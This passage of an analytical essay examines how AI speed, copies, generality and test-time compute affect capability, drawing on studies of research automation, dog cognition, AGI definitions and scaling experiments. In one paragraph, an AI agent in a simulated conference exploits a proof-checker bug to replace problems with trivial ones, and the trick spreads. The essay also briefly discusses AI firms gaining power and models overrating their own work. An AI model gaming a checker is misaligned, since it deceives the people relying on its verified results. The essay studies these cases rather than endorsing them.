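| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
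| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

For most projects, the early gains in thinking speed matter most. If a project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting, a tenfold increase in thinking speed makes the whole project more than five times faster, but a further hundredfold increase doesn't double that. Engineers who want faster progress would then do better to shorten the waiting than to make the minds faster still.

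Fast minds could help with that too, which the formula leaves out. With centuries of thinking time between two experiments, they might find that half of the planned ones were unnecessary. In the drug example, this would cut the waiting to six months and make the project almost 20 times faster than it was originally. They could also replace some experiments with simulations. But Genewein and colleagues note that nobody can simulate the weather, living organisms or whole economies precisely enough to avoid waiting for the real thing. At some point, thinking more about an experiment must also help less than doing it.

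A thousandfold increase in speed would have close to its full effect on work that involves almost no waiting. A mathematician needs nothing from the outside world except an occasional paper, and a programmer can run most tests in minutes. Most work in medicine, farming and construction involves a lot of waiting, so the same increase would transform some fields long before others.

### What a thousand copies add

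A thousand people can translate a thousand times as many letters as one person, because each can work on a different letter. Adding people helps less when they all work on a single scientific problem, because they repeat one another's work, wait for one another and spend time in meetings. In a common model, output grows as nᵃ, where n is the number of workers and a is between 0 and 1. If a is ½, output grows as the square root of n, so 1,000 copies achieve about 32 times as much as one.

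The result depends heavily on the exponent, which is an assumption. With an exponent of 0.7, the thousand copies would achieve 126 times as much as one, and with 0.3 only eight times as much. With an exponent of 0.5, the square root, it would take a million copies to match one mind running a thousand times as fast. These figures illustrate Grace's point that more speed is worth more than more copies.

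Another problem is that copies of one program tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose we average 1,000 forecasters' estimates of a quantity. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the average is about 32 times smaller than one forecaster's. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, it is only about 1.4 times smaller, and adding another million forecasters would barely help. Giving the copies different instructions and reading material can make them less alike, though it is hard to say by how much.

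Amdahl's law also limits what speed and numbers can achieve together. Under the square-root assumption, a thousand copies that each think a thousand times faster would do the thinking in the drug project about 32,000 times faster than one person. The whole project would then go 10 times faster, compared with 9.9 times with speed alone. The copies would be far more useful working on a thousand different drugs at once, if there were enough laboratories and patients. Numbers matter more than speed to a society that needs many drugs, although a patient who needs one particular drug would benefit more from speed.

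History also gives some reason to expect diminishing returns. According to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, steadily improving computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues answer that training 18 times as many people takes many years, whereas a company might start 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours if it moved computers from other work. That is a good answer about thinking, but chip researchers also need factories and equipment, which no one can copy that quickly.

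### The slow corporations

AI research is an especially important case, because better AI could speed it up further. In a 2025 thought experiment, Greenblatt (who wrote most of it) and Lifland ask how much faster AI research would go if AI did all of it. They suggest starting from the opposite case, because most people find it hard to imagine researchers 50 times faster than today's but may have some idea of what would happen if researchers were 50 times slower.

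| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | All at the median of a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has grown quickly | All at the level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

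NormalCorp resembles a future AI company. AutomatedCorp is the same company after 200,000 AIs have taken over the research, each as good at it as the best people and 50 times as fast. Both have the same total amount of computing, so the comparison shows what the workers contribute.

Greenblatt guesses NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. If so, AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly hampered but AutomatedCorp would hardly gain has to explain why more speed stops helping at exactly the speed human researchers work today.

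The guess of a twentyfold gain already allows for large losses. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many workers as NormalCorp, each 50 times as fast, so it does 2,500 times as much work, and the work is better. Greenblatt treats output as growing with the number of workers raised to a power of about 0.3, so having 50 times as many workers multiplies output by a little over three. Their speed raises the total to about 160 times. By Amdahl's law, if work that goes 160 times faster yields a twentyfold gain, over 95% of progress in AI research depends on the researchers' work and under 5% on things they can't speed up. Someone who thinks computing power limits a fifth of the progress should expect at most a fivefold gain.

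Readers objected to the comparison in several ways. One pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and couldn't finish a normal training run in a week. This reader argued that it would fail mainly because AI research methods have adapted to the present mix of people and chips. A fairer SlowCorp would have developed in a world where researchers had always been that slow, and would have automated far more of its experiments. It would still be behind, but the reader could not say how far. The objection seems right, and it makes the guess much less convincing, since the method relies on people having better intuitions about the slow case than the fast one.

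Another reader suspected that progress is limited by how many experiments researchers can run on models nearly as large as the largest ones. If researchers had only been able to experiment on models as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, they might never have discovered how to train models to reason or use tools. If the reader is right, 200,000 brilliant researchers would mostly wait for their turn on the big computers. Greenblatt replied that they could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near its size. By his estimate, they would give up the equivalent of a little over four years of progress in algorithms, which he thought was not so bad at that pace.

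A third objection was that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and someone would have to sort through the results. The reader who raised it thought a tenfold gain was more likely than a twentyfold one. Greenblatt answered that even if the gain from extra workers scaled with an exponent of 0.4, about the lowest he had heard of, having 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to working five times as fast, and the AIs would also be 50 times as fast themselves.

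Greenblatt's best argument is about aliens who are 50 times slower than we are. They could draw up the same table, with our situation as their AutomatedCorp, and they would be wrong to conclude that faster researchers would hardly help. But the argument can't hold at every speed. If it did, every further step would bring another tenfold gain from the same chips, and Greenblatt accepts that there is some limit. The thought experiment shows that we have no special reason to think we are at that limit, but only experiments that vary the amount of labour could show how far away it is.

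The research organisation Forethought names two main obstacles to rapid self-improvement in AI software. A fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. If a generation now takes a year, including three months of training, infinitely fast researchers could produce one every three months, four times as fast as now. To go faster, they would have to shorten the training.

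Large numbers of AI workers may matter more outside research than in it. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about 10% of productivity growth to private research and development, and about half to giving workers more equipment. On these figures, a hundred million artificial clerks, drivers and accountants would do more for the economy than a hundred thousand artificial scientists. That seems likely at first, but the figures come from a time when researchers were scarce and expensive, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when researchers are plentiful and cheap.

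### An organisation made of human-level minds

If individual AIs stopped improving at about the human level, Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of them might still become superintelligent. They set a high bar for this, since they compare superintelligence with large organisations of experts and not with one person. They support the idea with a list of advantages that digital minds have over biological ones and that grow as computing power does:

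- They can take in and produce information faster.
- They can think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
- They can hold much more in working memory and memorise far more.
- They can move from one computer to another, even while running.
- Anyone with enough computers can copy them perfectly, including everything they have learned.
- They can share experience directly, so that what one copy learns can improve all the others.

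Most of this is speed and numbers, but a larger working memory could be an advantage in quality if many important problems can't be divided into parts.

The number of copies could become very large. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, higher spending and more efficient programs together increase effective computing power about tenfold each year. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, so for every AI running today, there could be more than one for each person on Earth. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the computing cost of a fixed job to fall by at least three quarters a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost a little under $1,000 in ten years. They add that more advanced systems might need much more computing power, which would leave fewer copies.

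An organisation of AIs might also waste less effort than a human one. Human companies need layers of managers because nobody can talk to 50,000 employees, whereas an artificial chief executive might come close to doing so. Grace observed in *Superintelligence 5* that companies and governments are slow compared with the people in them. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, the company reacts only as fast as one employee can, and any cleverness has to come from procedures that others worked out months before. An AI organisation that could hold a meeting in a second could use its combined knowledge before the thief left the shop.

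For Genewein and colleagues, the main question is perhaps which tasks such groups suit, rather than whether the groups are possible. The route looks most plausible for tasks that divide into many parts and whose results are easy to check. Translating a large program into another programming language is a good example, because the parts are mostly separate and tests can show whether each one works. Genewein and colleagues mention a case from 2026 in which AI did this for 500,000 lines of code in under two weeks. Searching an operating system for security flaws and screening a million chemical compounds for a possible drug are similar tasks. If each attempt at a problem has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, though this helps only if someone can recognise it.

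Extra copies are less likely to help with tasks in which each step depends on the one before, since they have nothing to do until that step is finished. A novel or a legal strategy also has to fit together as a whole, and adding many authors rarely improves a novel. Long experiments limit the gains too, as Amdahl's law implies. The hardest problems are those that need a concept no member of the group can form. Genewein and colleagues take seriously the possibility that today's models can only recombine human concepts and would be superhuman only in speed and memory. They think collectives might still overcome this limit, which is true if many small steps are enough, but they do not explain how a group would reach an idea that none of its members can reach.

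Good checking becomes more important as the number of copies grows, because fast communication spreads mistakes as efficiently as discoveries. In a 2026 study that Genewein and colleagues describe, Davide Paglieri and colleagues had a group of AI agents prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to others. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually started a boycott, but they had no way to stop the rest.

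### Firms instead of geniuses

According to an argument that gained attention in 2026, AI is more likely to gain power through automated firms than through one machine that outthinks everyone, which is what people who worry about superintelligence often imagine. These firms would outcompete human ones by ordinary commercial means. Power in human societies comes mostly from the trust and authority that get large numbers of people to work together. Heads of government, for example, are rarely the best abstract thinkers in their countries.

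Richard Trevithick, who pioneered the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave. His inventiveness brought him little power, but Britain had many people like him, and together they helped to make it the leading industrial country. The economist Garett Jones has found a similar pattern in test scores. A person's score predicts their income only modestly, but a country's average score is much more closely related to its wealth. Jones argues that this is because people benefit from capable neighbours, who save more and cooperate better.

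This fits what speed and numbers can do. A firm with a million competent, tireless and cheap workers could drive its rivals out of business without a single brilliant one. But such examples don't prove that intelligence matters little for power. Heads of government have already passed a demanding selection, which someone far below average in ability would probably have failed. Intelligence can therefore be necessary for gaining power even if it doesn't explain the differences among those who gain it.

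The contrast between a genius and a firm is also less sharp for software than for people. Trevithick could not copy himself ten thousand times to form a company whose members all remembered the same plans and trusted one another. An AI that could get enough computers might do this in a day, although it would still need customers, suppliers and legal permission to trade, most of which would come at human speed.

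## From 2018: wide usefulness without much intelligence

A million artificial workers are of little use unless each can do its job, but many jobs don't take much intelligence. Evans took this idea to an extreme when he suggested that AGI might be hugely useful but no cleverer than a dog. Psychologists have studied dogs closely, so we can check whether they do combine broad abilities with modest intelligence.

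### What dogs can do

*In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018) compares experiments on dogs with experiments on three overlapping groups of animals: the order Carnivora, which includes cats and hyenas; social hunters, such as chimpanzees and dolphins; and domestic animals, such as horses and pigeons. Dogs belong to all three groups. Many recent publications had implied that dogs were unusually clever, and Lea and Osthaus wanted to know whether dogs did better than their membership of these groups would predict.

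Lea and Osthaus found that dogs are ordinary at learning to associate events and do not excel at physical problems. Dogs have an excellent sense of smell, but so do some other species. They find their way around well, though homing pigeons do far better. Their most impressive results are in social tasks, where they are good at following human signals, such as pointing, and at learning from what others do. But some other carnivorans use human signals better, and chimpanzees and dolphins are clearer imitators. Chimpanzees also make tools for later use and inspect marks on their own bodies in a mirror, which no experiment has shown dogs doing. Lea and Osthaus concluded that there is "no current case for canine exceptionalism".

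They did not try to rank species by intelligence, and they warned that researchers have rarely tested different species in the same way. So "no cleverer than a dog" doesn't specify a level of intelligence. A machine could match a dog at following a pointing finger and be far worse than a hyena at opening a box. Dogs may also be cleverer than the phrase suggests. According to *Popperian Dogs*, a 2026 review, some of what pet dogs do is better explained by inference than by association alone.

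### Whether dogs have general intelligence

Spearman found that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, which led psychologists to posit a general factor of intelligence, *g*. Arden and Adams (2016), in *A general intelligence factor in dogs*, looked for the same pattern in 68 border collies. The dogs had to find their way around barriers in four different layouts, follow a pointing gesture, and choose between two quantities. Dogs that got around the barriers quickly also tended to score well on the choice tasks. In the model that best fitted the results, a general factor and three narrower ones together explained 68% of the variation in scores, and the general factor alone explained 17%.

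This is low by human standards. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a paper about wild birds, gives the figure as about 40% for people and 30% to 60% in several studies of other animals. The comparison is rough because the figure depends on which tests researchers choose.

Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, objected that three tasks, one of them unreliable, and a single breed were not enough to settle the matter. They tested 129 dogs, 59 of them mixed-breed, on seven cognitive tasks. In one, the dogs had to get treats out of a wobbling toy, and in another they had to discover that new behaviours would earn them sausage. After the team removed measures that were unreliable or unrelated to the rest, the others fell into two groups, problem solving and learning. Dogs that were good at one tended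 to be good at the other (a correlation of 0.47), and the best-fitting model had a general factor above both. Dogs that scored highly on this factor also learned a separate task in fewer trials. But they were more active and more interested in new objects, so the factor may partly reflect eagerness.

There is now reasonable evidence for a general factor in dogs, but it concerns differences between dogs, not the range of things one dog can do. If all dogs could learn only two tricks, and those that were good at one were good at the other, the general factor would be strong even though every dog's abilities were very narrow.

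Evans needs a single animal with a wide range. Dogs have one within their own way of life. They can find food, learn rules, navigate, and respond to other animals and people, mostly without excelling, so "general but not clever" describes them fairly. The description doesn't fit if the range is everything people want done. Dogs herd sheep, guide blind people and find explosives, but trainers may spend months teaching a dog one of these jobs, and the jobs rely heavily on the dog's nose, legs and willingness to cooperate. Evans's machine would have to be far more general than any dog.

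### Measuring generality separately

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) asked in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* whether a system could be general without being very intelligent, like an assistant that could do a wide range of things but only simple ones. To answer this, they needed to measure generality and capability separately.

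They begin with a measure of how difficult each problem is, such as the number of items someone has to remember to solve it. For each level of difficulty h, they then record ψ(h), the share of problems that an agent solves. Four quantities follow:

- Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh. This is the area under the curve when difficulty runs along the horizontal axis.
- Moment: M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh. This also adds up the agent's successes, but gives harder problems more weight.
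- Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²). This shows how far the agent's successes are from all being at the easy end.
- Generality: Γ = 1/S.

An agent that solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it has a capability of 5 and a moment of 12.5. Its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite. Any agent with a single cut-off like this is perfectly general, even if the cut-off is low.

Suppose two office programs are given problems with difficulties from 0 to 10, and at every level half the problems are about numbers and half about words. The first, the clerk, solves everything up to difficulty 2, half of the problems from 2 to 4, and nothing harder. The second, the accountant, solves every number problem but no word problems.

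| | Clerk | Accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2 + 1 = 3 | 5 |
| Moment | 2 + 3 = 5 | 25 |
| Spread | √(10 − 9) = 1 | √(50 − 25) = 5 |
| Generality | 1 | 0.2 |

The accountant is more capable, but the clerk is five times as general. The clerk is also more predictable. A perfectly general agent that can solve one problem can solve every easier one, and the clerk comes close to this. Knowing a problem's difficulty doesn't help you predict whether the accountant will solve it.

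Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found real cases like the accountant. They compared how well 48 people and 12 programs continued series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most people, because they solved some hard series and failed simple ones that followed another kind of pattern. In a test with distorted pictures, people and macaques did consistently better on the easiest ones, but none of the six neural networks did. Machines were therefore jagged well before today's chatbots. In most of the tests, however, the more capable agents were at least as general as the rest, so there was no overall trade-off between capability and generality.

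The results depend on how difficulty is measured. Among 419 programs that identified species of iris, the more capable ones were less general by one measure and slightly more general by another.

An agent can also become less general by improving. Suppose the agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 learns to solve half of the problems from 5 to 10. Its capability rises from 5 to 7.5, but its generality falls from infinity to 0.4, though it can still do everything it could before. The formula measures how even an agent's abilities are rather than how broad they are, so a very broad system can still get a low score because it is exceptionally good at some of its tasks.

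### DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", also separated generality from performance. They put both in one table, shown here with some of their examples:

| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Calculators | Websites that pass small tasks to people |
| 1. Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and other chatbots of 2023 |
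| 2. Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None in 2023 |
| 3. Expert: in the top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
| 4. Exceptional: in the top 1% | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5. Superhuman: better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None in 2023 |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were competent at short essays and simple programming, but Morris and colleagues put them at level 1 because they were weaker at most other tasks. The ability to learn new tasks counts towards the level, but physical skills don't.

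Evans's dog doesn't fit anywhere in this table, because even the lowest level of general AI is as good as an unskilled person. The table also has no category between narrow and general. A customer service program that handles refunds, lost passwords and late deliveries is more than narrow, but it is hardly general. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the table for this and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

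That proposal, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), also notes that a general technology changes society only if it keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to further inventions that work with it. Electricity did all of this with no intelligence, so Evans is right that something can be enormously useful without being clever.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, whom Vinge had argued against in 1993, gave a different account of broad usefulness in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One might translate contracts, another design circuits and a third check the designs for faults. Developing AI is also a set of such tasks, so some services would help to build new ones. Eventually the collection could do almost anything people wanted,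 including learning new tasks, though no single service would have general intelligence.

For example, the office's accountant program could be paired with one that solves every word problem but no number problems. Each has a capability of 5 and a generality of 0.2, but together they solve everything, so the pair has a capability of 10 and perfect generality. This only requires someone to send each problem to the right program.

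However, it can be hard to send a problem to the right service. A divorce settlement involves tax, law, the value of a house and two people who may no longer trust each other, and a good answer to one part depends on the others. A service that divided up such a problem would have to understand a little of every part, so it would need much of the breadth that Drexler wanted to leave to the collection as a whole.

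AI's development since then only partly fits his account. One large language model can draft a contract, correct a program and explain a blood test, so a single system is much broader than any of the services he described. But developers also connect these models to search engines, calculators and proof checkers, and assign separate roles to copies of the same model, which is closer to his picture. A customer who gets a good answer often can't tell whether it came from one broad system or several narrow ones.

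### What a cat has

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, agrees that language models are useful. In March 2026 The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quoted him as saying that they were becoming really good at writing code and would probably become useful more widely, but he did not think they would lead to human-level intelligence. He has a commercial interest in being right, because he left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI, a company trying to build systems that understand the physical world.

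LeCun's position had not changed by 22 November 2026, after an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. When Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves anywhere in any conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) includes some of the replies he got. One person pointed out that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, and another that driverless cars were carrying paying passengers.

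LeCun's best argument is that text leaves out much of what children learn by seeing. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reports his estimate that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes alone as a large model gets from text. The model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that is up to 90 terabytes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes. LeCun thinks children use this visual data to understand objects, space and cause and effect, which people seldom write down.

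The comparison is less conclusive than it looks. Most of what a child sees is almost the same as what the child saw a second earlier, whereas text is a summary of what somebody found worth mentioning. Children born blind also grow up to be intelligent. The figures also weaken LeCun's other argument, because a child who has taken in 100 terabytes by the age of four has had a lot of training by the age of eight.

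He is still right that there is a large gap. Engineers have long known it as Moravec's paradox. It was easier to get computers to do calculus than to get robots to walk across a cluttered room. A cat can jump onto a shelf full of vases without knocking any over. Nobody can say exactly what the cat knows that a robot doesn't, partly because, as Lea and Osthaus remark, cats cooperate less than dogs in experiments.

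LeCun's criticism is almost the opposite of Evans's suggestion. Evans imagined a machine with an animal's general intelligence but no brilliance, while LeCun sees machines that are brilliant in places but lack the understanding that even a small animal has.

### General or universal

LeCun also doubts that general intelligence exists at all. He made this claim on a podcast in December 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered him on X (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*).

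LeCun argued that people use "general intelligence" to mean human intelligence, which is very specialised, and that our sense of being general is an illusion. His example was chess. People are bad at it compared with machines because playing well means searching through a vast number of possible moves, and people have neither the speed nor the memory for that. The illusion would be easy to explain, since people mostly judge themselves on tasks they can at least attempt.

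Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A finite system can't be equally good at every possible task, so it has to specialise to some extent. But brains are still extremely general, in his view, because they are approximately Turing machines and could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering.

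The example of chess is the stronger half of this reply. Evolution did not prepare anyone to design aircraft, so human ability clearly extends far beyond the tasks that shaped it. The argument from Turing machines is much the same as Deutsch's, and LeCun can accept it because people's time and memory are limited, even if they might play perfect chess without those limits.

Part of the dispute is over what "general" means. People are general if it means able to learn a very wide range of tasks, but not if it means good at every possible task. The dispute is also about how uneven human abilities are when people don't set the standard, which is a factual question. The letter series offer a little evidence, because Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measured difficulty using the theory of computation rather than what people find hard. People still solved mostly the easier series, and their generality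 was 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that difficulty makes no difference. This supports Hassabis, though only for one kind of puzzle. If difficulty were measured by the number of moves a player must search, people might look as narrow as LeCun says.

Hassabis and LeCun disagree less about existing machines. Fortune (2026) reported in January that both thought the AI systems of the time were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. LeCun has since backed a proposal to replace the term AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". According to The Decoder, the researchers behind it argue that a definition limited to human abilities isn't general.

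### Ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure the unevenness. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Psychologists who design intelligence tests divide human cognition into a number of broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of them, each worth 10% of the total:

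| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

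OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so 57% is out of date, but the pattern of scores is more interesting than the total. A model that scored between 5% and 6% on every ability would also reach about 57%, and it would be much closer to Evans's dog. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. A dog does better at the latter, since it remembers for years where its owner keeps food.

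The scores also don't show how far a model exceeds people. The mathematics tasks stop at the level of an educated adult, so a model that can do calculus gets the same 10% as one that proves famous conjectures. A recent model's true profile would have much higher peaks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on DeepMind's levels, finds that existing tests don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

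### Paid work and easy questions

Tests of ordinary work show whether systems with such uneven abilities can finish a job. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects, and "useful for many things but not very good at them" was a reasonable description. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

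An assistant with only modest ability at everything would score close to zero on this index, however many small tasks it could do, because clients don't accept unfinished work such as half an animation. A system that matches professionals on two projects in five has more than modest ability, but it still falls short on the other three. Even a high score doesn't require ideas that professionals couldn't have had.

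For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own research work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of employees. No model fully met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people.

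These results are the best current evidence for something like Evans's view. The models could attempt every task and did much of the work well, but they lacked judgement about what mattered. However, the tasks all came from one organisation whose staff specialise in this work, and two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Models also make mistakes on easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy but at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly every time, including on slightly altered versions of a question. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers.

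Such lapses add up over a job with many easy steps, just as small errors do in a long piece of reasoning. The exam exaggerates the problem because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had got wrong. But these lapses help explain why a system that can do expert mathematics may still need supervision when it fills in a form.

Evans's dog is therefore a poor model of the leading AI systems. They are broad, as he imagined, but far above most people at some tasks and below a child at a few others, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's word "strange" suits them better than "modest". The first AGI might also be superhuman at many things from the start. A jagged system becomes as able as a typical person on most tasks only when enough of its weaker abilities have caught up, and its strongest abilities will still be superhuman by then unless they decline in the meantime.

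A machine more like the clerk could still become common because it would be cheaper to run. Someone who wants help with shopping lists, reminders and polite emails doesn't need a model that can prove theorems, and a small one that does easy things reliably would be enough.

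## From 2021: experiments on trading thinking time for ability

A small, cheap model that can handle only simple tasks, such as writing shopping lists, might manage harder work if it had longer to think. If intelligence were only speed, a weak mind with enough time would always match a strong one. Nobody can test this by giving a mediocre mathematician a thousand years, but researchers can test it on programs. They can take a finished model, change only the amount of computation it uses for each answer, and see what improves. They call this computation test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

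### The exchange rate in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Because the board can be any size, Jones could make the game harder in small steps, from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks learned by playing against themselves with DeepMind's AlphaZero method, which combines a network that suggests promising moves with a search through what might follow. Training improves the network's initial assessment of a position, and the search is the thinking done before each move.

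An agent with twice as much training compute as its opponent won about two games in three. Jones then varied the amount of search on the 9×9 board, from 1 to 512 positions per move, and found that a network with a tenth of the training needed about 15 times as much search to play equally well. At that rate, a network with a hundredth of the training would need about 225 times as much.

This is close to what we would expect if intelligence were only speed. Playing strength rose smoothly. Jones had wondered whether it would jump, which might have meant that a network had achieved a key insight. The results also resembled a game in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to their compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time, as does a Hex player with twice the compute. The better player may simply have had more strategies to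 choose from, though Jones accepts that the resemblance could be a coincidence.

Even in Hex, thinking time can replace training only up to a point. Each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, so more thinking eventually added little. At Jones's rate, a search of 512 positions makes up for about 200 times less training, which is a small difference by the standards of language models. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength also grew predictably with training in Connect Four and Pentago, but these are also board games, where the rules determine who has won.

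### A small model against one 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied the same question in language models. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. They had the model answer each problem 2,048 times, then sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often it was right.

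Snell and colleagues then gave the model more time in two ways. It could revise its answer repeatedly, or it could write many separate answers and let a verifier, another trained model, pick one. Revising worked best on easy problems, while harder ones often needed a mixture of revisions and separate answers. When the researchers matched the mixture to the difficulty, they did as well with 64 answers as by picking the best of 256 separate ones.

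The main comparison was with a model about 14 times larger that answered straight away. Both sides had the same total computation, including training. Since the small model is cheaper to train, it can spend the savings on thinking, but the savings have to cover every question anyone ever asks it. If a model writes R tokens in use for every token it trained on, and its rival is M times larger, it can afford to think M + 3(M − 1)/R times as much. With M = 14, the three cases that Snell and colleagues tested work out as follows:

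| Tokens written per training token (R) | Extra thinking the small model can afford |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

On easy and intermediate problems, the small model generally did better when use was light. On the hardest problems, extra thinking helped very little, and the computation was better put into a larger model. The larger model also did better when use was heavy.

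The result for hard problems is partly circular, because the "hardest" problems were those the small model had got right least often in 2,048 tries, so more tries were unlikely to help it much. But that definition doesn't guarantee that a larger model would do better on them at its first attempt.

Models have improved since these experiments. PaLM 2 was so bad at correcting itself that Snell and colleagues had to train it specially to revise its answers. OpenAI's o1, released later in 2024, had learned to work through a problem at length, and most leading models since then have done the same. They use extra time much better, and many more problems are now easy for them. Yet *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (October 2026) still describes the same pattern. The first short attempt solves the easy questions, no feasible amount of reasoning solves the hardest,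 and extra reasoning helps only with those in between.

Running several copies of a model at once can sometimes also shorten the wait for an answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared one long chain of reasoning with many shorter chains run in parallel, with the answer chosen by vote. The parallel chains used more tokens but could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times as fast.

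### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to spend more time is to keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 500 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 39% | 693 |
| One in a million | 0.05% | 693,000 |

A model that fails 99 times in 100 is almost certain to succeed at least once in 500 attempts, while one with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt almost never will. In only five attempts, both would probably fail every time, so they would look equally incapable.

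Bradley Brown and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts in 2024. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Software suits this method because automatic tests can show whether a repair works. On mathematics problems without such a test, the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising up to 10,000 attempts, but voting and trained verifiers stopped improving at picking out the correct answer after a few hundred.

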